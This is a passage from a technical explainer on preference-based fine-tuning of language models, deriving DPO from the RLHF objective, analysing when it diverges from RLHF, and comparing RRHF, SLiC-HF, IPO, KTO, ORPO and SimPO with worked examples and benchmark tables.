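Reports on how much staleness matters seem to conflict. Yan and colleagues, who developed OPPO, found that a staleness of 5 slowed learning and lowered quality. But *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition math and code while learning more from each sample. On tasks that included preference tuning, *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports high accuracy even as staleness grew, and speedups of at least four times.

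The favorable results come from methods designed for stale data, so they don't show that ordinary PPO or GRPO would do as well. Staleness figures are also hard to compare between papers that use different learning rates. Song and colleagues' reasoning implies that 5 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ can move the policy as far as 50 at $10^{-7}$.

The learning rate also determines whether less frequent weight transfers are worthwhile. Lambert notes that asynchronous training could make it easier to spread a run over several data centers, because the system could send weights between them less often. Suppose an update takes 10 seconds and each transfer halts training for 40 seconds. The average time per update is 15 seconds with a transfer every 8 updates, and 12.5 seconds with one every 16. But if plain GRPO is already at its highest stable learning rate, the longer interval requires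 halving that rate. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, the run then needs twice as many updates and takes 67% longer.

A run with a learning rate well below the limit could use the longer interval without this penalty, but it would gain little if transfers are fast. If a transfer takes 2 seconds, as in LlamaRL, doubling the interval from 8 to 16 saves only about 1% of the time per update.

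## How does a closed-form loss remove the sampling loop?

DPO trains the policy on existing responses, so it doesn't need to sample from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the RLHF objective in closed form. The solution is a formula for the best policy under any reward, and it can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting that expression into the usual reward-model loss gives a loss that trains the policy directly.

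### The best policy for a given reward

The KL penalty is an average over the policy's responses, and so is the expected reward. For one prompt, the RLHF objective is therefore a single sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

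This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. But the denominator's values don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

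The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on controlling robots.

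Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{r}$ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the last column. The best policy scores 1.03 on the objective, compared with 0.70 for the reference model. Always answering C scores only 0.39, because the KL penalty subtracts 1.61 from the reward of 2. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this penalty, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy answers C more than 99.99% of the time.

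### Why the formula is not enough by itself

With real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up. Sampling doesn't help much either, because $Z(x)$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which a few rare responses can dominate. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, one response in 100,000 has a reward of 2, and all others have a reward of 0. The rare response has a weight of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which makes $Z$ about 4,850. A sample of 1,000 responses would miss it 99% of the time and so estimate $Z$ as 1.

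The sum has an exact value for some rewards. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each response's raw reward with its rank, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, or about 2,203 for $\beta = 0.1$. The difficulty is then estimating each response's rank.

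### From rewards to policies

DPO keeps the raw reward and gets rid of $Z(x)$ by algebra. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The unknown sum is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, so the sum cancels:

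$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, the logarithm of its probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference model. In the example above, C's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.53, a log-ratio of 0.97, and B's falls from 0.30 to 0.29, a log-ratio of −0.03. The two log-ratios differ by 1, the true difference in reward.

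The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The DPO loss is the average over all stored pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the loss used to train an ordinary reward model, with the reward set to $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward.

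After a reward model is trained, RL normally still has to find the policy that maximizes its reward. The implicit reward doesn't need this step, because every policy is already the best policy for its own implicit reward. Multiplying $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$ gives $\pi_\theta$, whose probabilities already add up to 1. Fitting the implicit reward to the preferences therefore trains the policy at the same time.

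Rafailov and colleagues prove that subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt turns any reward function into an implicit reward, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. In the example, subtracting 1.03 from the original rewards gives implicit rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Because the shift is the same for every response to a prompt, restricting rewards to this form changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

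### What "closed form" means here

"Closed-form" refers to two facts here. The best policy for a given reward has an explicit formula, and a program can compute the loss and its gradient exactly from stored pairs. Lambert emphasizes the second fact in his book chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The policy's weights have no formula, so developers still have to find them by gradient descent, which Rafailov and colleagues did in batches of 64 pairs.

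DPO's loss is simple to compute because the responses already exist. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which the policy can compute in one forward pass. DPO doesn't need to sample tokens, the step in RLHF that gradients can't pass through, so ordinary gradient descent works.

A batch of pairs still gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset, as in any supervised training. But the dataset stays the same when the policy changes, so DPO, unlike RL, never needs new samples.

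### One preference pair

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 relative to the reference model, making it about 7.4 times as likely. Training has also lowered the log-probability of the dispreferred response by 1 relative to the reference model. The margin is 3, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.3. Under the implicit reward, the predicted probability that people choose the preferred response is then $\sigma(0.3) = 57.4\%$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$.

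The gradient of the loss, for one pair, is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

A gradient descent step moves the parameters along the bracket, toward a higher probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the dispreferred response. The factor in front scales the step, and here it is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.3) = 0.0426$. The table shows how this factor changes with the margin.

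| Margin relative to the reference model | Scaled by $\beta$ | Predicted preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −3.0 | 4.7% | 3.049 | 0.0953 |
| −3 | −0.3 | 42.6% | 0.854 | 0.0574 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.0500 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 57.4% | 0.554 | 0.0426 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.0047 |

Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get up to twice the starting weight, while pairs with a large correct margin have almost no further effect. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would also be 0.554 if the preferred response had fallen by 1 and the dispreferred one by 4.

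The reference model also has influence only through the weight, because it is frozen and contributes nothing to the bracket. Without the weight, every pair would keep pushing with the same force however far the policy had moved, and the push would never end because a log-probability has no lower limit.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this unweighted update under its older name, unlikelihood training. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of the dispreferred responses' probability. They left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons, so the evidence is limited to two sample summaries and a remark that the output was generally meaningless. Still, the gradient gives reason to expect this failure.

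### What leaves the loop and what stays

DPO needs no rollouts, no separate reward model and no value model. It also doesn't need advantages, importance ratios or clipping, which are used to learn from sampled responses. Because there is no generation engine in the loop, there is no training-inference mismatch to correct and no need to send new weights to other GPUs for generation.

The closed-form loss still uses the reference model and the constant $\beta$. The reference model's weights never change, so a program can compute its log-probabilities for all the stored responses once, before training, and save them, as Lambert recommends.

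A model still has to write the responses in the preference pairs. For an experiment on movie reviews, Rafailov and colleagues had a fine-tuned GPT-2 write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier ranked them, which gave six pairs per opening. The model wrote all 100,000 continuations before training began, so the researchers could reuse them in every run.

Ideally the reference model generates the responses, because the derivation measures the trained model against it, but developers often reuse public datasets of responses from other models. When the model that generated the data was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

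According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets now use a strong language model's judgments instead of human ones. Some developers choose which models write the responses so that the better response is obvious. For Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, the preferred responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

DPO also can't use prompts without labeled responses, such as those in InstructGPT's RL stage.

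### When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy only under certain conditions. Even then, PPO may not reach that policy, and the two methods may produce different intermediate policies during training.

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test for this. For every three responses A, B and C to a prompt, the log-odds that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A must add up to zero.

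Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each with log-odds of 1. The model adds these log-odds, so it predicts that people prefer A to C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If the real figure is also 73%, the ranking is still consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the closest fit predicts 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. A larger model would not fit better, because the restriction comes from giving each response a single score.

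Cyclic preferences are worse. Suppose one labeler ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent, yet two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so DPO leaves the policy unchanged. Individuals can be inconsistent too. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) cites research going back to Tversky in 1969 in which people's choices were intransitive and changed over time.

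RLHF has this problem too, because the standard reward model makes the same assumption. Fitted to the same pairs, it would arrive at the same compromise scores and lead to the same best policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, distinguishes RLHF's assumption that scores can replace pairwise preferences from its assumption that a reward model will generalize to the policy's new responses. DPO avoids the second assumption but still depends heavily on the first.

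In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a further condition, that the best RLHF policy must give the preferred response the higher probability. It may not do so if, for example, the reference model makes the dispreferred response 148 times as likely as the preferred one, a log-ratio of −5. If the preferred response's reward is 0.3 higher and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy adds 3 to the log-ratio, raising it to −2, so the dispreferred response is still 7.4 times as likely.

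Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods then optimize different objectives, but the derivation above never uses their condition. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, the DPO loss is also lowest when the log-ratio has risen by exactly 3, so DPO also stops at −2. Their example does show that the shared objective can preserve the reference model's bad behavior, but it doesn't show that the methods have different optima.

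### When the policy can't express the optimum

The formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses. A language model can't, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, and changing the probability of one response changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the reward closest to the true one among those the model can express. Which reward is closest depends on how often people compared each pair of responses.

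This can go wrong even with unlimited, noise-free data (labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly). In one constructed example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one-third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the first response therefore always lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward.

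Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. People prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ settles at about 0.1. The probability of the best response falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. Maximizing the RLHF objective directly would give a $\theta$ of about −0.05 and an average reward of 2.02. DPO would also move $\theta$ in the right direction, to about −0.04, if the dataset had equal numbers of all three comparisons.

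RLHF does better here because it uses the comparisons only to learn the rewards, then looks for the best policy the model can express. This requires a good reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. The two methods do equally well if both the reward model and the policy are expressive enough. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy isn't expressive enough, while DPO does at least as well if the limitation is only in the reward model, which DPO doesn't use.

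Shi and colleagues also explain why the policy is more likely than the reward model to fall short. A reward model only has to score finished responses. Matching $\pi^*$ can require a complicated policy even when the reward is simple, because the policy generates one token at a time and has to adjust each token's probability for the rewards of every possible continuation, weighted by how likely the reference model is to generate them.

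Their tests on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters agree with the theory, although the tests used an online version of DPO. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, but worse when they trained the whole policy and gave RLHF a weak reward model.

### When the data leave responses out

Both methods need enough labels to estimate the preferences. If people compare the same two responses many times and choose the first in 73% of cases, the DPO loss is lowest when the scaled margin is about 1, because $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. With a single label, the observed frequency is 100%, and a larger margin always lowers the loss on that pair. In theory, $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but here that limit has to come from the policy's limited flexibility or from stopping training early.

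DPO may also need more labels than a reward model does. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simplified two-token task in which the reward depends on only a few of many features. A reward model can take advantage of this sparsity, but it is obscured in the more complicated target that the policy has to learn. In their tests with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

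More labels for the same responses don't help control how often the policy produces responses that nobody compared. Suppose the best policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model almost never produces a third. A policy with probabilities of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10 has the same ratio between the first two. If the dataset compares only those two, both policies have the same DPO loss, even though the second produces the third response 10% of the time.

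Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) build their main proof in *The Importance of Online Data* on a case like this. If the reference model gives the third response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite, even though DPO fits the rewards of the other two almost perfectly. Real language models give nearly every string some probability, so the divergence is finite but can still be large.

RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so the penalty applies to any response the policy starts to generate. If a reward model's scores always lie between −1 and 1, moving away from the reference model can gain at most 2 in reward, so the best policy's KL divergence from it can't exceed $2/\beta$. RLHF still needs a reward model that is accurate on the responses a policy within that limit might generate, while DPO needs data that cover every response the policy might move toward.

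Song, Swamy and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs but adds a KL penalty on newly sampled responses. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The new responses need neither labels nor a reward model, but the policy must again generate responses during training.

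## How do the proposed losses widen the margin, and how do they differ?

DPO is one of several losses that train a policy directly on stored responses. Most of them widen the margin between preferred and dispreferred responses, but they measure that margin differently and stop widening it at different points, if they stop at all. They also differ in whether they use a reference model, adjust for response length or need paired responses.

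Yuan, Yuan and colleagues published *RRHF* (rank responses to align human feedback) in April 2023, a month before SLiC-HF and DPO. They wanted to replace PPO with a method that used fewer models and had fewer settings to tune. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues then proposed IPO (identity preference optimization) to stop DPO from widening margins without limit, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) for responses labeled only as good or bad. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) dropped the reference model in *ORPO* (odds ratio preference optimization), as did Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) in *SimPO* (simple preference optimization).

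### One pair under seven losses

Let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ be the policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and dispreferred responses, and let $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ be these divided by each response's length in tokens. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the two responses. DPO's margin is then $r_w - r_l$.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Reference model | Length normalized |
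|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | $\max(0,\ \bar\ell_l - \bar\ell_w) - \ell_w$ | No | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta - \ell_w + \ell_l) - \lambda\,\ell_t$ | No | No |
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w - \beta r_l)$ | Yes | No |
| IPO | $\big(r_w - r_l - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ | Yes | No |
| KTO | $[1-\sigma(\beta r_w - \beta z_0)] + [1-\sigma(\beta z_0 - \beta r_l)]$ | Yes | No |
| ORPO | $-\bar\ell_w - \lambda\log\sigma(\log o_w - \log o_l)$ | No | Yes |
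| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar\ell_w - \beta\bar\ell_l - \gamma)$ | No | Yes |

In SLiC-HF, $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of a target response, such as a human-written summary. In ORPO, $o$ is the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p = e^{\bar\ell}$ is the response's average probability per token. In KTO, $z_0$ is a reference point shared by many responses, and the loss's two brackets also work separately, so KTO doesn't need pairs.

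In the DPO example, training raised the preferred response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the other's by 1, so the margin relative to the reference model is 3. If the two log-probabilities are now −40 and −45, the raw margin is 5. If the responses have 20 and 30 tokens, their average log-probabilities per token are −2.0 and −1.5, so the per-token margin is −0.5. The next table leaves out the fine-tuning terms of RRHF, SLiC-HF and ORPO.

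| Loss | Settings | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | None | $\max(0,\ -1.5 + 2.0)$ | 0.5 |
| SLiC-HF | $\delta = 1$ | $\max(0,\ 1 - 5)$ | 0 |
| DPO | $\beta = 0.1$ | $-\log\sigma(0.3)$ | 0.554 |
| IPO | $\tau = 0.1$, so the target is 5 | $(3 - 5)^2$ | 4 |
| KTO | $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0$ | $[1-\sigma(0.2)] + [1-\sigma(0.1)]$ | 0.925 |
| ORPO | None in this term | $-\log\sigma(-0.607)$ | 1.04 |
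| SimPO | $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | $-\log\sigma(-4 + 3 - 1)$ | 2.13 |

The scales differ, so IPO's 4 doesn't mean that it changes the policy more than SimPO does. But whether the margin is wide enough does depend on the loss. It is already wide enough under SLiC-HF, it has to grow by 2 under IPO, and the two responses are in the wrong order under the three losses that average over tokens.

### When the push stops

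SLiC-HF uses a hinge, a penalty that falls linearly as the margin grows and stays at zero once the margin reaches $\delta$, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. RRHF's hinge sets no minimum margin and reaches zero as soon as the preferred response is more likely per token. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues left out the minimum because the results were good without it and tuning it took time. In both methods, the fine-tuning term keeps training the policy after the hinge reaches zero.

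IPO's squared error is smallest at a margin of $1/(2\tau)$ and rises on both sides, so it narrows any margin wider than that. (The published version multiplies the loss by $\tau$, which changes only its scale.) DPO's logistic loss has no minimum, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it can keep widening margins when the labels rarely conflict.

The table shows how much each loss falls per unit of extra margin, with the settings above and a reference model that already favors the preferred response by 2. A negative number means the loss narrows the margin.

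| Margin relative to the reference model | Raw margin | SLiC-HF | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | −6 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 32 | 0 | −50 | 0.005 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues chose the squared error to keep the KL penalty effective when preferences are nearly certain. In effect, RLHF and DPO maximize the log-odds that a response wins a comparison. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the log-odds as much as going from 50% to 91%, and a certain win has infinite log-odds, which overwhelm the KL penalty whatever its weight. IPO instead maximizes the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1.

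Most datasets label each pair once, so every preference in them looks certain. In the earlier example of a 73% preference, using one label instead of many raises IPO's best margin from 2.3 to 5 (with $\tau = 0.1$), while DPO's becomes infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this is less of a problem for RLHF in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

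The IPO paper's experiments used only three or four possible actions, not a language model. With three actions and one comparison of each pair, DPO learned to always choose the winning action for every value of $\tau$ tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\tau$ was large.

SimPO also has a target margin, $\gamma$, but its loss keeps pushing after the margin is reached. This happens when the gap in log-probability per token is $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.5 with the settings above. The push is then still at half its maximum strength, and it drops to 27% of the maximum when the gap is 1 and 5% when it is 2. Without $\gamma$, the push would already be down to 27% at a gap of 0.5, so the margin delays the decline. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) instead describes the push as lasting only until the gap reaches $\gamma/\beta$.

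Meng and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ made the trained model rank more held-out pairs correctly. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares its answers with reference answers, rose and then fell. A larger $\gamma$ also lowered the probability of the preferred responses. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) points out that SimPO directly controls only the gap between the two responses, not the probability of either one.

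### Leaving out the reference model

DPO and IPO measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so they can leave a pair in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model favors the dispreferred response by 6. IPO reaches zero loss after a change of 5, when the policy still favors the dispreferred response by 1. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general version of this result. SLiC-HF would keep widening the margin until the policy favored the preferred response by 1, a change of 7.

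Meng and colleagues had a similar objection to DPO. They found that after DPO training, the dispreferred response still had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. They argue that a loss should train the quantity that guides generation, and that the trained policy generates text without a reference model.

This last point is only partly right. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the best, often ranks them by average log-probability, but ordinary sampling produces each text according to its total log-probability. In the example above, the policy is 148 times as likely to sample the preferred response as the dispreferred one, although SimPO counts the pair as wrongly ordered.

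SLiC-HF has no reference model, so its second term keeps the policy from drifting by raising the probability of good target responses. Zhao and colleagues report that an explicit KL penalty worked about as well in their earlier research, but the penalty requires an extra copy of the weights.

RRHF fine-tunes on the best response to each prompt. The responses can come from any model or from people, and Yuan, Yuan and colleagues used up to six per prompt. The trained policy was about as good as the best of its training samples. With Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, choosing the best of four samples gave an average reward of −0.97. RRHF policies scored −1.03 or −0.96, depending on how the samples were drawn, and PPO scored −1.03. When people compared the −1.03 RRHF policy with PPO, RRHF won 27 times, lost 25 and tied 48.

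When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, the probability of the rejected responses rose too. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the general style of the data, and its loss has no term that lowers the probability of rejected responses. Their method, ORPO, therefore adds a small preference term to the fine-tuning loss, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 to 0.25 in their larger models, and combines fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage.

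Using odds instead of probabilities makes little difference in the example. It multiplies the gradient of each response's average log-probability by $1/(1-p)$, which is 1.16 for the preferred response and 1.29 for the other. The factor becomes large only when the policy assigns every token a probability close to 1, reaching 10 at $p = 0.9$.

On AlpacaEval 2, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) scored 6.35% with ORPO and 0.78% with fine-tuning followed by DPO. But Hong and colleagues' DPO baselines may have been weak, because the one they trained from Llama 2 7B produced text they could not evaluate.

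SimPO has neither a reference model nor a fine-tuning term. Meng and colleagues found that the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model still stayed reasonably small, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. They saw no collapse with proper tuning but acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

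### Adjusting for length

A response's log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. If the preferred response is longer, a loss based on raw totals has to raise its probability a lot to put it ahead. Meng and colleagues warn that this can teach the policy to favor text because it is long.

A test of SimPO without length normalization supports this. The policy wrote long, repetitive responses, and its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one Mistral 7B model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the scores less, to 16.8% and 30.9%.

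DPO partly corrects for length without a special term, because long responses also have low log-probability under the reference model, so the log-ratio cancels much of the difference. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability after training, and found 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it.

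SLiC-HF has neither correction. When Zhao and colleagues used it to train a policy directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the policy's summaries kept getting longer without stabilizing. Training was steadier when the fine-tuned model first wrote eight summaries of each post and a separate ranking model chose the better and worse ones. Both steps happen before training, so the training loop still contains no sampling.

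The second version produced SLiC-HF's best-known result. People preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter model to those from OpenAI's six-billion-parameter PPO model by 66% to 34%. The two models had not differed significantly after supervised fine-tuning. However, the SLiC-HF summaries were longer, averaging 36.9 words against 33.0 for PPO, and when Zhao and colleagues controlled for length, the win rates were similar.

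The ranking model also had 11 billion parameters, more than PPO's reward model. When an 11-billion-parameter reward model replaced it, the preference shrank to 56% versus 44%, which was not statistically significant. These results support the claim that SLiC-HF could match this PPO model with a much smaller policy, but not that it was clearly better. The comparison with PPO did not include the version trained directly on human pairs.

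### Learning without pairs

KTO needs only a label for each response, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These labels are cheaper and more common than comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues based the loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point and become less sensitive to changes further from it.

The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The loss falls when a good response's log-ratio rises above $z_0$ or a bad response's log-ratio falls below it. If the policy moves away from the reference model on everything, $z_0$ also rises, so the loss on good responses does not fall.

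Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and sets the average to zero if it is negative. The estimate is biased but takes only one extra forward pass. Gradients don't flow through it, so it affects only each example's weight in the update.

The KTO paper's phrase "maximize the margin" describes KTO only loosely, because a single response has no margin. If the data contain both halves of a pair, KTO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, which usually widens the margin. But the gradient weight on each response depends on its log-ratio's distance from $z_0$, not on the margin. Suppose the log-ratios are 30 and 29 and $z_0 = 0$. DPO gives this pair a gradient weight of 0.048, close to its starting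 value, because the margin is only 1. KTO gives each response about a tenth of that weight, because both log-ratios are far from $z_0$.

KTO's weight also shrinks for examples that the policy gets badly wrong. For a good response 30 below the reference point, the weight is 0.0045, whereas DPO gives a weight of 0.095 to a pair with a margin of −30. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this protects against wrong labels but may also make KTO ignore hard examples that are correctly labeled. They expect DPO to do better when the preferences are clean and consistent.

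The losses also differ in how they handle contradictory labels. The best policy under DPO, as under RLHF, can still make the worse response more likely if the reference model favors it strongly enough. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens when the reference model makes B more than about 58 times as likely as A. KTO's update keeps raising the probability of A relative to B, which is an advantage only if the developer wants the majority view to override the reference model.

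Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia and Llama models from about 1 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. GPT-4 judged the models' responses against those in the dataset. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

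KTO also worked with very uneven data. Llama 7B trained with KTO still beat the DPO version after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave the rest about 13 times the weight. In a human evaluation of Mistral 7B models on 214 prompts each, people preferred KTO's responses over those in the dataset 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO's, a statistically significant difference. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, at 65.2% and 60.0%.

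### Comparing the losses under equal tuning

A new loss often looks better than the old ones in the paper that introduces it, partly because its inventors know how to tune it. Meng and colleagues tried to avoid this by tuning every method. The table gives each method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The "base" models went through supervised fine-tuning on public data, while the "instruct" models were ready-made chat models.

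| Loss | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

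SimPO came first in every column and DPO second. KTO's rank relative to DPO depended on the setup. Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, and reported AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 12.5% for KTO and 7.8% for DPO. Without the length adjustment, Meng and colleagues reported 9.1% for KTO and 12.5% for DPO. A learning rate that favored KTO is unlikely to explain the difference, because Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default rate for most of their comparisons and recommend a rate 2 to 10 times as high for KTO.

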